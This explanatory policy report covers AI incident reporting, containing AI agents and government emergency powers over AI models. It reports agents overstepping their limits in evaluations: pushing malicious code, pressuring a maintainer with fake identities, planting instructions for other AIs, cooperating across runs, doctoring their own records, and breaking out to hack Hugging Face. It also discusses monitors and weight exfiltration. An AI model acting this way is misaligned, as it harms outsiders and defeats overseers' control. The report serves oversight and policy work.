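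American aviation adopted this practice after a crash. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Since 1976, the Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected reports of such near misses from across the industry.

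Pilots send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally will not fine pilots or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation if they reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Airlines must still notify accident investigators immediately when a plane crashes, and victims' families can sue. A statute keeps the investigators' formal report out of those lawsuits, but families can prove the facts in other ways.

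*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), written for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed a voluntary AI reporting hub on this model. NIST would run the hub because it works closely with industry and has no enforcement powers. Companies, researchers and members of the public could report, and could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. A company that let the hub share a redacted version of its report would get fuller access to other companies' reports. The proposal put the cost at $10–25 million a year, and the low end of that range equals CAISSI's entire budget.

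NIST's independence looks less secure than it did in 2024, now that the White House has removed one of the centre's directors and asked its officials to report informally to political staff. A company might hesitate to report its own incidents to an agency whose files a political appointee could ask to see. Congress could address this by making the reports confidential by law and giving the hub's director a fixed term.

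GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recommends that reporting regimes include near misses and give companies reasons to report early and frankly, according to Hoefer. The American agencies already accept near-miss reports, but reporting is voluntary, and a company gains little by disclosing an embarrassing near miss that nobody else knows about.

The White House has tried both threats and incentives. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes how it embraced legal liability in October 2026 as a way to enforce AI safety, which raised the question of who would pay when a model goes wrong. The Super Intelligence Force warned developers that they had to report and fix security incidents or face consequences. But at a private meeting on 12 November, officials from the same task force urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for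 cyber incidents for 12 months, and possibly longer, because the old standards for taking action might discourage companies from sharing information. The account of this meeting in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) is based on an unnamed administration official.

The officials identified a real problem, but companies would be unwise to rely on their solution. Agencies have received only a recommendation, and the administration changed its position within a month. The relief would not bind state attorneys general, European regulators or private plaintiffs. An AI safety group has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, and a House Democrat has circulated a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

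The November plan also seems to offer broader protection than aviation does. The FAA protects pilots who promptly admit honest mistakes, but not after an accident. The public account of the White House meeting includes no exception for a company that ignored warnings, delayed its report or let an agent damage someone else's systems. Without such limits, a careless developer could gain immunity from regulators by sending one email. A better law would protect prompt reports of near misses and keep the reports out of court, while leaving companies liable for harm to outsiders.

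Employees need protection because a company can decide not to report something its staff consider dangerous. California's law forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law would probably not protect an engineer who wanted to tell the Philadelphia police about a false tip, because the danger was not catastrophic.

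## How is an AI agent stopped once it exceeds its limits?

The organisation running an AI agent can stop it by cutting it off from the model that chooses its actions, shutting down the computer it works on or blocking its network connection. This takes minutes if the organisation has prepared, but noticing that the agent has exceeded its limits often takes much longer. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shut down its own agents within an hour of the first alert, but by then they had been targeting real people and organisations for up to three days.

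An agent consists of at least one model plus software, known as scaffolding, that gives the model tools and carries out its commands. Without the model, the agent can't choose new actions. But programs it has already started may keep running, and nobody can unsend messages it has sent, so responders have to do more than switch off the model.

### AISI's incident of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, describes a routine comparison of a new cyber range, or simulated network, with an existing one. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block misuse for hacking, and given the agents open internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unapproved action on the live internet.

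| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. Agents also tried to get other people to run harmful code, and tried to plant instructions for other AI systems to follow. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because somebody was careful.

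Mythos 5 went beyond its task in about a fifth of its runs, but this is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

The agents used an internet connection that AISI had left open on purpose. None of them broke out of its sandbox, the isolated environment that separates a test from the institute's other systems. AISI therefore disagrees with the commentators who have counted the incident among the summer's escapes.

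### The ten practices

The voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 divides the work into five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate the monitors and secure them. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Mitigate the unwanted activity and shut it down. |
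| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before the agents resume work. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls this the federal government's most detailed advice on securing the environments in which companies test models. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) says the advice applies especially to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. That fairly describes what AISI was testing in July. The NSA's announcement (2026) encouraged every organisation that uses such systems to adopt the practices.

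Much of the advice comes from ordinary cybersecurity. Robert Saul, who manages Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, argued in the programme for NIST's May workshop (NIST, 2026) that each phase of the traditional procedure needs rethinking when attackers target a model or an autonomous agent. A control incident changes the procedure even more because the agent is the source of the trouble. Unlike ordinary malware, which mostly does what its author programmed, an agent can try another route when something blocks it, may behave differently the next time, and starts out inside the organisation's systems with access the organisation gave it.

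### Preparing for an agent that looks for weaknesses

Most of the preparation falls to the engineers who build the agent's environment. NIST, NSA and CISA advise them to give an agent only the information, systems and tools that its task requires. If the agent needs the internet, the engineers should limit it to an approved list of addresses where possible and route its traffic through a monitored gateway. They should also use a fresh machine for each run, discard it afterwards, and let agents communicate with each other only through intended channels.

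AISI already had fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except its cyber ranges, where it allowed full internet access to measure what a capable attacker could do with it. AISI had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as the models improved.

The American agencies tell engineers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in a system's setup. A forgotten password might go unnoticed on an office network for years because few employees look for one, but an agent with a hard task may try every means of access it can find. The agencies are particularly concerned about channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model without monitoring, because the operator could then no longer stop the agent by cutting off the original model.

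Operators should also tell the agent what its task includes and what is off limits. AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought models trained to behave well needed such instructions. In a number of runs, it had also misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly believed it had to go beyond its task to solve the challenge. That error is only part of the explanation, since agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report lists five possible factors, including the disabled safeguards, the internet access and the missing prohibitions.

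Before a run starts, the organisation should have a control policy that sets a response to each of several particular events, and software that enforces it automatically. For example, if an agent tries to reach an address that is not on the approved list, the gateway could block the connection and pause the run. Without automatic enforcement, an agent that exceeds its limits overnight may keep running for hours before anyone reads the alert.

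Automatic shutdown is easy to justify in testing because a false alarm does little harm. Stopping a harmless GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest range would typically waste less than a day and less than $200. Stopping an agent that runs a hospital's appointments would do far more harm, and the hospital would need staff who could take over. The agencies' guidance is mainly for training and evaluation, where an organisation can stop an agent first and investigate afterwards.

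Somebody also has to test the controls by attacking them before anyone relies on them. The agencies recommend using both people and AI systems for this, but using AI only where it could not harm critical systems if it exceeded its limits.

### Drills

The agencies recommend drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting, but there is little public evidence about how well they work for AI agents. CISA held two tabletop exercises in 2024, in which participants talked through an invented emergency. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry attended the first, at a Microsoft site in Virginia, according to SecurityWeek. They discussed how to share information and respond when a cyber incident involves an AI system. In the second, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tested a draft playbook for working together, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense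 Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, offers a shorter exercise. In a 60-minute role-play, participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting.

These exercises can reveal that two departments each expected the other to call the government, but they cannot test whether a stop command works, because no real agent is running. CISA's first exercise also concerned incidents that disrupt an AI system's behaviour, whereas AISI's agents were working hard on the task they had been given.

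A more demanding drill would use a real agent in a sealed copy of the test environment. The organisers would have the agent take a harmless but forbidden action without warning the security team, then time how long it took to disconnect every machine. Until somebody publishes results from such drills, AISI's real incident is better evidence of how quickly an organisation can react.

### Noticing that something is wrong

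On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team received an alert that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code it had submitted.

This was partly luck. AISI's general security monitoring had picked up unusual traffic, but AISI was not monitoring the agents' actions in real time. Their unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and it might well have continued for longer if the agent had used only ordinary connections.

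Ordinary security software looks for known signs of an attack, such as a malicious file or a login from an unusual location. But an agent's steps can look harmless when viewed separately. Opening an account and commenting on a software project are both normal, and only someone who knows the agent's task can tell that it shouldn't be doing them. The monitor therefore has to track what the agent is trying to achieve as well as where its data goes.

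People can't read all of this material. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, president of METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they test, because there is so much data. When Anthropic searched its records after the summer's incidents, the first screening flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Reading them at one minute each would take one person about 77 years of full-time work.

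The American agencies nevertheless warn against relying on AI alone to monitor AI. AISI's results support the warning, since GPT-6.2 Astra overlooked many known safety violations when it reviewed transcripts. A second copy of the same monitor would help little if it missed the same cases. A gateway that blocks unlisted addresses makes different mistakes, because it does not judge the agent's intent. Experts who spoke to Johnson's publication, CyberScoop, favoured combining people, technical controls and AI. The people can then concentrate on the cases the other two flag.

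The monitors also need protection. An agent that can edit its own logs or switch off an alarm could make a failed test look like a passed one, so the logs should go to a system that the agent cannot change.

### Stopping the agent and keeping the evidence

After finding the malicious code, AISI's staff formally treated the matter as a security incident. They halted the related tests and cut off their colleagues' access to the strongest models. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines, before they knew how many runs had gone wrong. They were right not to wait, because later agents were using what an earlier one had left behind. Ending only the run that had triggered the alarm might have left others to continue its work.

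A full shutdown involves roughly these steps:

1. Responders end the run or cut off access to the model, so that the agent can't choose further actions.
2. They block its network connection and cancel any passwords or access keys it could have used.
3. They isolate the machine without wiping it and stop any programs the agent started.
4. They search other runs and outside websites for accounts, files and messages it left.

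The last step usually needs outside help. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, to remove what the agents had left there and warn the users the agents had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties.

After a control incident, investigators need the agent's full transcript, its instructions, the exact version of the model and the scaffolding settings, as well as the disks and server logs they would copy after an ordinary break-in. They can't reconstruct the incident just by running the agent again, because the same instructions may produce different behaviour. Single-use machines help with containment, but deleting them can destroy evidence unless the software first copies the records elsewhere.

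AISI's incident shows why private records matter. When somebody publicly questioned the code the agent had submitted, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The edited pages alone would have misled an investigator. AISI had records of all 122 runs. It searched them with software and had experts analyse them by hand.

Even with good records, AISI could not be certain when the agents understood they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed everything was an exercise. NIST lists monitoring and evidence collection among the subjects that need further work.

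### When the agents may go back to work

After an ordinary attack, a company removes the intruder, closes the security hole and restores its systems from a clean backup. A control incident differs because the organisation may redeploy the same model with the same tendencies. The organisation therefore needs stronger containment than before, or a model that its developer has changed.

The agencies want senior executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after staff have told them about the risks. This gives the decision to people who have the authority to delay a launch but also the most to lose from a delay. The guidance partly addresses this by recommending independent, external auditors. According to Johnson, critics complain that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why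 the companies don't use established incident response firms. A serious case may need both, because incident response firms know how to trace a break-in and METR knows more about how models behave. AISI also chose METR for an independent review of its incident.

In August, the AI Security Institute (AISI) promised tighter network controls on its cyber ranges and said staff would have to justify internet access each time. It was also introducing monitoring that could flag or block an agent's actions as they happened, adding checks that its tasks were solvable, and auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. On 1 October, it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

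AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a month before that update, so it was examining new models before all the work was finished. That is reasonable for a test that needs no internet access. But the later Zero Energy tests still contained a setup error. Nobody has reported harm from it, but AISI had promised extra checks on its tasks, and the American agencies warn that agents will find this kind of mistake.

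### What the replays found

The AI Security Institute has since run simulations to test whether models would repeat the behaviour. On 28 September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

AISI published its second report on the incident, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in October. In replays of the July scenario, AISI told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. This did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have attacked less partly because they suspected a test.

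The replays weaken the most reassuring explanation of the incident, that the agent would have stopped if it had known a real person was involved. The model may not have believed what AISI told it, however. Telling a model that a person is real is also different from forbidding it to contact anyone, so clear prohibitions may still help. But an operator would be unwise to rely on prohibitions alone when a network block can enforce the same limit. AISI had already concluded in August that good containment should not depend on a model "choosing not to test its boundaries".

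### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face in July 2026, the same month as AISI's incident. In *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the American think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Mehta (2026) blames deep flaws in both frontier developers' cybersecurity and AI regulation.

At OpenAI, the technical controls failed to keep the agents inside the test. AISI's sandbox held, but AISI had given its agents open internet access and wrongly assumed that they would use it only for the task. A stricter sandbox would have been the obvious remedy at OpenAI but would not have helped AISI, which needed limits on the internet access it had allowed.

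The companies' monitoring also fell short. Cybersecurity experts found that the environments AI companies used that summer lacked adequate technical controls and outside monitoring, according to Johnson. OpenAI later announced isolated test environments and "universal monitoring" of risky actions by its Astra agents, including during training and evaluation, according to a news story on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. This suggests that its earlier monitoring had gaps. AISI's monitoring was not designed for the job either, but it raised the alarm, and the shutdown that followed worked.

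Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion. In the AISI case, the agent tried to deceive a project's maintainer, but the maintainer was cautious and rejected the code, which protected the project during the three days when AISI was unaware of the problem. Other organisations can't count on being so lucky, and the agencies' advice to prepare applies to them as well as to developers.

The two organisations also differed in how much they disclosed. A week after the alert, AISI published an account that included its own mistakes. OpenAI reported the hack to the European Union's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient. A public institute can more easily be frank because it has no product to sell and no competitors to fear.

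### What a shutdown cannot do

AISI could cut off Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because both are closed models that run on servers their developers control. Nobody can do this for a model whose weights are public, because each operator can shut down only its own copies. The same would be true if an agent copied its model's weights to an outside server, which is why the agencies want engineers to close off such channels beforehand.

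Shutting down an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. GitHub could remove the fake accounts, but recipients of the agent's messages had already read them or might still open an attached file. If an agent copies a company's customer records, containment can prevent further theft but cannot make the records secret again. The company has to change its passwords and warn its customers, as after any other break-in.

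A fast shutdown also doesn't help if nobody notices the incident. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (2026) points out that Claude's break-ins at three organisations might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic didn't find a fourth until August, seven months after it happened. Johnson reports that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer, a guess that only the companies have the logs to check. When a search of old logs finds an incident, the run has usually ended long ago, and the company can only trace the people affected and tell them what happened.

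## What powers can a government use in an AI emergency?

Neither Britain nor the United States has a law written for shutting down a dangerous AI model. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to shut one down. Britain would have to rely on an act that Parliament passed after floods, fuel protests and an outbreak of animal disease. China lists AI among the dangers in its national emergency plan, but its detailed guidance consists mostly of instructions for companies.

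Emergency powers are legal powers to demand information from a company, direct what it does or restrict a model during a crisis. A law that grants them has to settle five questions:

1. Who declares the emergency?
2. Who advises that person?
3. What may the government order?
4. How long does the order last?
5. Who reviews it?

The second question matters more for AI than for most disasters. A minister can see that a town is flooded, but only testers can tell whether a new model could hack a power company.

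| | China | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares | Local governments first, the State Council for the largest emergencies | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if time is short | The president under general emergency law; the commerce secretary acted without a declaration in June 2026 |
| Who advises | Ministries and their technical bodies | Ministers' crisis committee and scientific advisers; AISI has no legal role | Nobody that the law names for AI |
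| Possible orders | Suspend a service, restrict communications in an area | Almost anything proportionate, within the UK | Depends on the statute; in June 2026, an export licence requirement |
| Time limit | Until the danger is under control | 30 days, renewable | One year for a national emergency, renewable; none announced for the June order |
| Who reviews | Mainly higher levels of government | Parliament within seven days, and the courts | Congress and the courts |

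As a regulator enforcing the AI Act, the European Union's AI Office can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, whether or not there is an emergency.

### China's plan and response guide

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" with earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. Two months after the plan came out, President Xi Jinping used a Politburo study session to call for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

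Listing AI places it in a system that already has a chain of command, though it creates no new power. Under China's Emergency Response Law, local governments act first and hand over to higher levels when they can't handle an emergency. Chinese officials also have less need for a special shutdown law because regulators can already suspend a public AI service that breaks the rules, and the State Council can approve temporary limits on communications in an area during a major public-security emergency.

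The detail comes from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with a model, and into four levels of severity. China normally grades emergencies as ordinary, relatively major, major or especially major, and the grade helps to decide which level of government takes charge. The guide also borrows the four phases of the Emergency Response Law:

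1. Prevention and preparedness: a company invests in its response before anything happens.
2. Monitoring and early warning: it watches continuously for trouble, preferably with software that checks the model's inputs and outputs in real time.
3. Response and rescue: it acts quickly on any emergency it finds.
4. Recovery and reconstruction: it assesses how well it responded.

If someone planted a backdoor in a popular chatbot, the company would therefore have a plan to follow. It is less clear what the state would do if the company didn't follow it. Zhang and colleagues also find that Chinese AI rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes is underdeveloped. They want regulators to make developers commit in advance to test for certain dangerous abilities and to take set measures if a model has them. Chinese officials would then have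 an agreed warning sign before an emergency, which they now lack, as do British and American officials.

Independent review is the weakest part of China's process for emergency orders, because the courts that could check an order answer to the same party leadership as the officials who gave it.

### Britain's general emergency law

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the British government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption to supplies of money, food or energy, so an attack by an AI agent that shut down part of the electricity grid would qualify. The regulations can ban an activity or confiscate property, and a minister could presumably use them to make a British data centre disconnect a model.

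The act has strict safeguards. Ministers may make regulations under it only if the need is urgent and existing laws might not be enough. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they expire after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. A court can overturn the regulations.

The act fits an AI emergency badly in other ways. The emergency must have happened or be about to happen, so a test showing that a new model could attack the grid might not qualify. Most of the computers that run leading models are abroad, where British regulations don't apply. Someone who disobeys them faces at most three months in prison or a fine. The government did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so officials have little experience of them.

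A September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", according to *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. That is a little too strong, because the 2004 act would apply once a disaster was under way, but it is fair for the days before one, when stopping a model would do the most good.

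### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Some of the British debate has since moved to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025 to protect essential services from hackers. As introduced, the Bill would let a minister instruct the organisations it covers to take specific steps, such as isolating a high-risk system, when national security is at stake. These organisations include hospitals, water companies and large data centres, but the Bill does not regulate AI developers as such. An attempted amendment would have gone much further by letting a minister shut down AI systems.

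In September 2026 the UK government refused to support a separate bill from Alex Sobel, a member of Parliament, that would have banned developing superintelligent AI. The government was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced some of these powers on 12 October. The government would amend its own Bill so that organisations identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, essential services reduce their risks from AI, and serious incidents can be properly reviewed. AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the department now responsible for digital policy would also work out how to contain AI agents, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026).

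None of these changes would let a minister stop a model. Richard Wainwright of the security company Okta welcomed them but wanted the Bill to consider kill switches too, because "everyone wants a 'big red button'" for rogue agents. The amendments would still improve the second link in the chain by giving ministers information about near misses on which to base decisions.

### How Washington took two models off the market

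On 12 June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. It required a licence before any foreigner could use either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

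Another American company had reportedly warned senior officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and make the models find unknown software flaws and write working attacks, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. An unnamed official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

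The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, a second letter allowed Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong people. Customers regained access to both models on 1 July.

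The Commerce Department regularly sends private letters like this, called "is-informed" letters. It has mostly used them to stop American companies from selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

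Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a law on emerging technologies and a rule against supplying foreign military intelligence services. Both were hard to justify, since the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using software remotely did not count as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department control over remote access, but the department wrote the letter as if it already had that power.

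### What the export order could and could not do

Anthropic disabled the models the day it received the letter with the order, whereas Congress would have needed months to pass a law. That speed was very valuable if the danger was as bad as officials believed.

Export law controls who receives a product, but the danger here came from what the product could do. If Anthropic had been able to check users' passports, an American criminal could have kept using both models. For two weeks, the order also locked out Anthropic's foreign engineers, who might have helped fix the safeguards. A company that tests a model on its own computers in California with American staff exports nothing, so the same power might have been useless against the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face the following month.

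Using export-control law in an AI emergency also meant following that law's procedure. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary licence applications. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the testing centre at NIST, according to S&P Global (2026). If that is right, a very small office supplied the evidence for taking two leading models off the market worldwide, and the public has not seen that evidence.

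The courts were too slow to help. The Next Web (2026) reported that on 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal judge to cancel the order. A week later the government withdrew the controls anyway. American courts can stop a president who exceeds the law, as the Supreme Court did in 1952 after Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War. But that ruling came eight weeks after the seizure, and the Anthropic order lasted less than three weeks.

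Members of both parties disliked what had happened. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected to making policy by private letter instead of through rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

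Other American emergency laws would be no easier to use. The president can declare a national emergency, but the best-known powers that come with it deal with foreign threats and transactions. A provision of the Communications Act lets the president close communications facilities in a war or under threat of one. Congress wrote it with telephones and telegraphs in mind, and a judge would have to decide whether it covers a data centre.

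### Five proposals for dedicated powers

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, wants Britain's long-promised AI bill to let the government obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Companies would have to report serious incidents. The scheme, modelled on British policy for biological threats, would include regular exercises with the leading AI companies.

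Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presents it as a response to the Hugging Face incident. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut off those systems. The homeland security secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

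Under recommendations California published on 18 November, the state would set baseline standards for AI companies and could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement by AI. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) names four outside advisers, including Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who once advised the US AI Safety Institute. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on legislation from January.

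The next day, two Democrats and a Republican in the House outlined the SAFE AI Act. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, it combines safety frameworks and incident reporting with "targeted emergency authority" over dangerous models (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Action | Safeguard |
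|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | An acute incident | The British government | Obtain information, direct companies, restrict models | Regular exercises, but no specific check on ministers in the summary |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A system that can cause catastrophic harm | US homeland security secretary | Slow down or shut down the system | Consultation with two other senior officials |
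| California's recommendations | An emergency | The state | Immediate shutdown | Independent testing of models; containment plans that someone has verified |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Serious and immediate danger | The federal government | Stop the model | "Due process", with the details still to come |

A Senate draft would give Washington the power to block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies. It would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). California could therefore lose its shutdown power soon after gaining it. The SAFE AI Act, by contrast, would let states go further. The difference matters because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all headquartered in California, so a state shutdown order could affect customers everywhere.

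None of this is close to becoming law. American bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act will have to reintroduce it unless it passes by 3 January 2027.

### Would these powers have helped in 2026?

In most of the year's known incidents, the agents had stopped before a minister could have ordered a shutdown.

A power to demand information would have been more useful. Australia's government could have asked OpenAI for its preliminary findings on the Medicare breach, but only if it had known about the breach. This is a reason to pair emergency powers with a duty to report, as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the SAFE AI Act do. It also means that Britain's modest October amendments might have made more difference to last summer's events than a power to shut down AI systems.

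Shutdown powers are for cases where the harm is continuing and the company can't or won't stop it. The weakness that officials saw in Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came closest to this, because the models were being sold and anyone who knew how to exploit it could have done so.

### Deciding what counts as an emergency

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, objects that "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgment and that nobody has specified what evidence would satisfy them. For example, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking and released it with safeguards. One official might call that a serious and immediate danger, while another might reasonably say the safeguards had dealt with it.

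Supporters can reply that emergency laws are usually vague because nobody can list every disaster in advance. The Civil Contingencies Act would not work if it applied only to floods above a certain depth. A fixed threshold for AI would also go out of date quickly, as AISI found with its cyber ranges.

The reply is sound, but it doesn't justify letting an official act on a single adjective in the law, without evidence. A law could keep the broad wording and list events that would normally justify action, such as an agent copying its own weights to an outside server. It could also require a written finding from the national institute before the order, or within two days of it if time is short. That would give AISI or CAISSI a defined role in an emergency, which neither has now.

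Both institutes now work close to political leaders, and their advice would be worth less if politicians could shape it. If an institute has to sign a finding, its director needs protection from political pressure, or the institute may tell the minister what he or she wants to hear.

### Misuse of the power

A government that can switch off a company's main product can use that power to punish the company. Just Security reports speculation that the administration singled out Anthropic in June because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk in February. No public evidence settles this, but the order was secret and its reasons were vague, so the government could not easily show that the suspicion was wrong.

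A few days before the letter, Heath (2026) criticised the administration's approach in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, arguing that the executive order of 2 June rests on broad discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking and the courts. After the Anthropic order, Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", which companies would almost certainly take as a warning.

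The June shutdown is evidence against the conclusion some people draw from this, that governments should not get any more power over AI. The shutdown went ahead without a dedicated law, and so without the safeguards such a law could have included. Under rules like those in Britain's 2004 act, Lutnick would have needed the legislature's approval by about 19 June, and the order would have had an expiry date.

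A new law would protect companies only if it replaced export controls as a way to restrict models for safety reasons. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act with careful due process but left export controls unchanged, an impatient official could still send a private letter. The Act's procedure would have to be the only one the government could use to restrict a model for safety reasons, and an administration of either party would probably resist that.

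Emergency orders need limits on renewal as well as expiry dates. Presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. An AI order that expires after seven days unless a judge or legislature extends it would allow enough time to investigate a flaw without becoming permanent through routine renewals.

### Untested shutdowns

Anthropic unintentionally gave the best demonstration so far that a developer can turn off a leading model for all its customers at once. But it could not turn the models off for only some customers.

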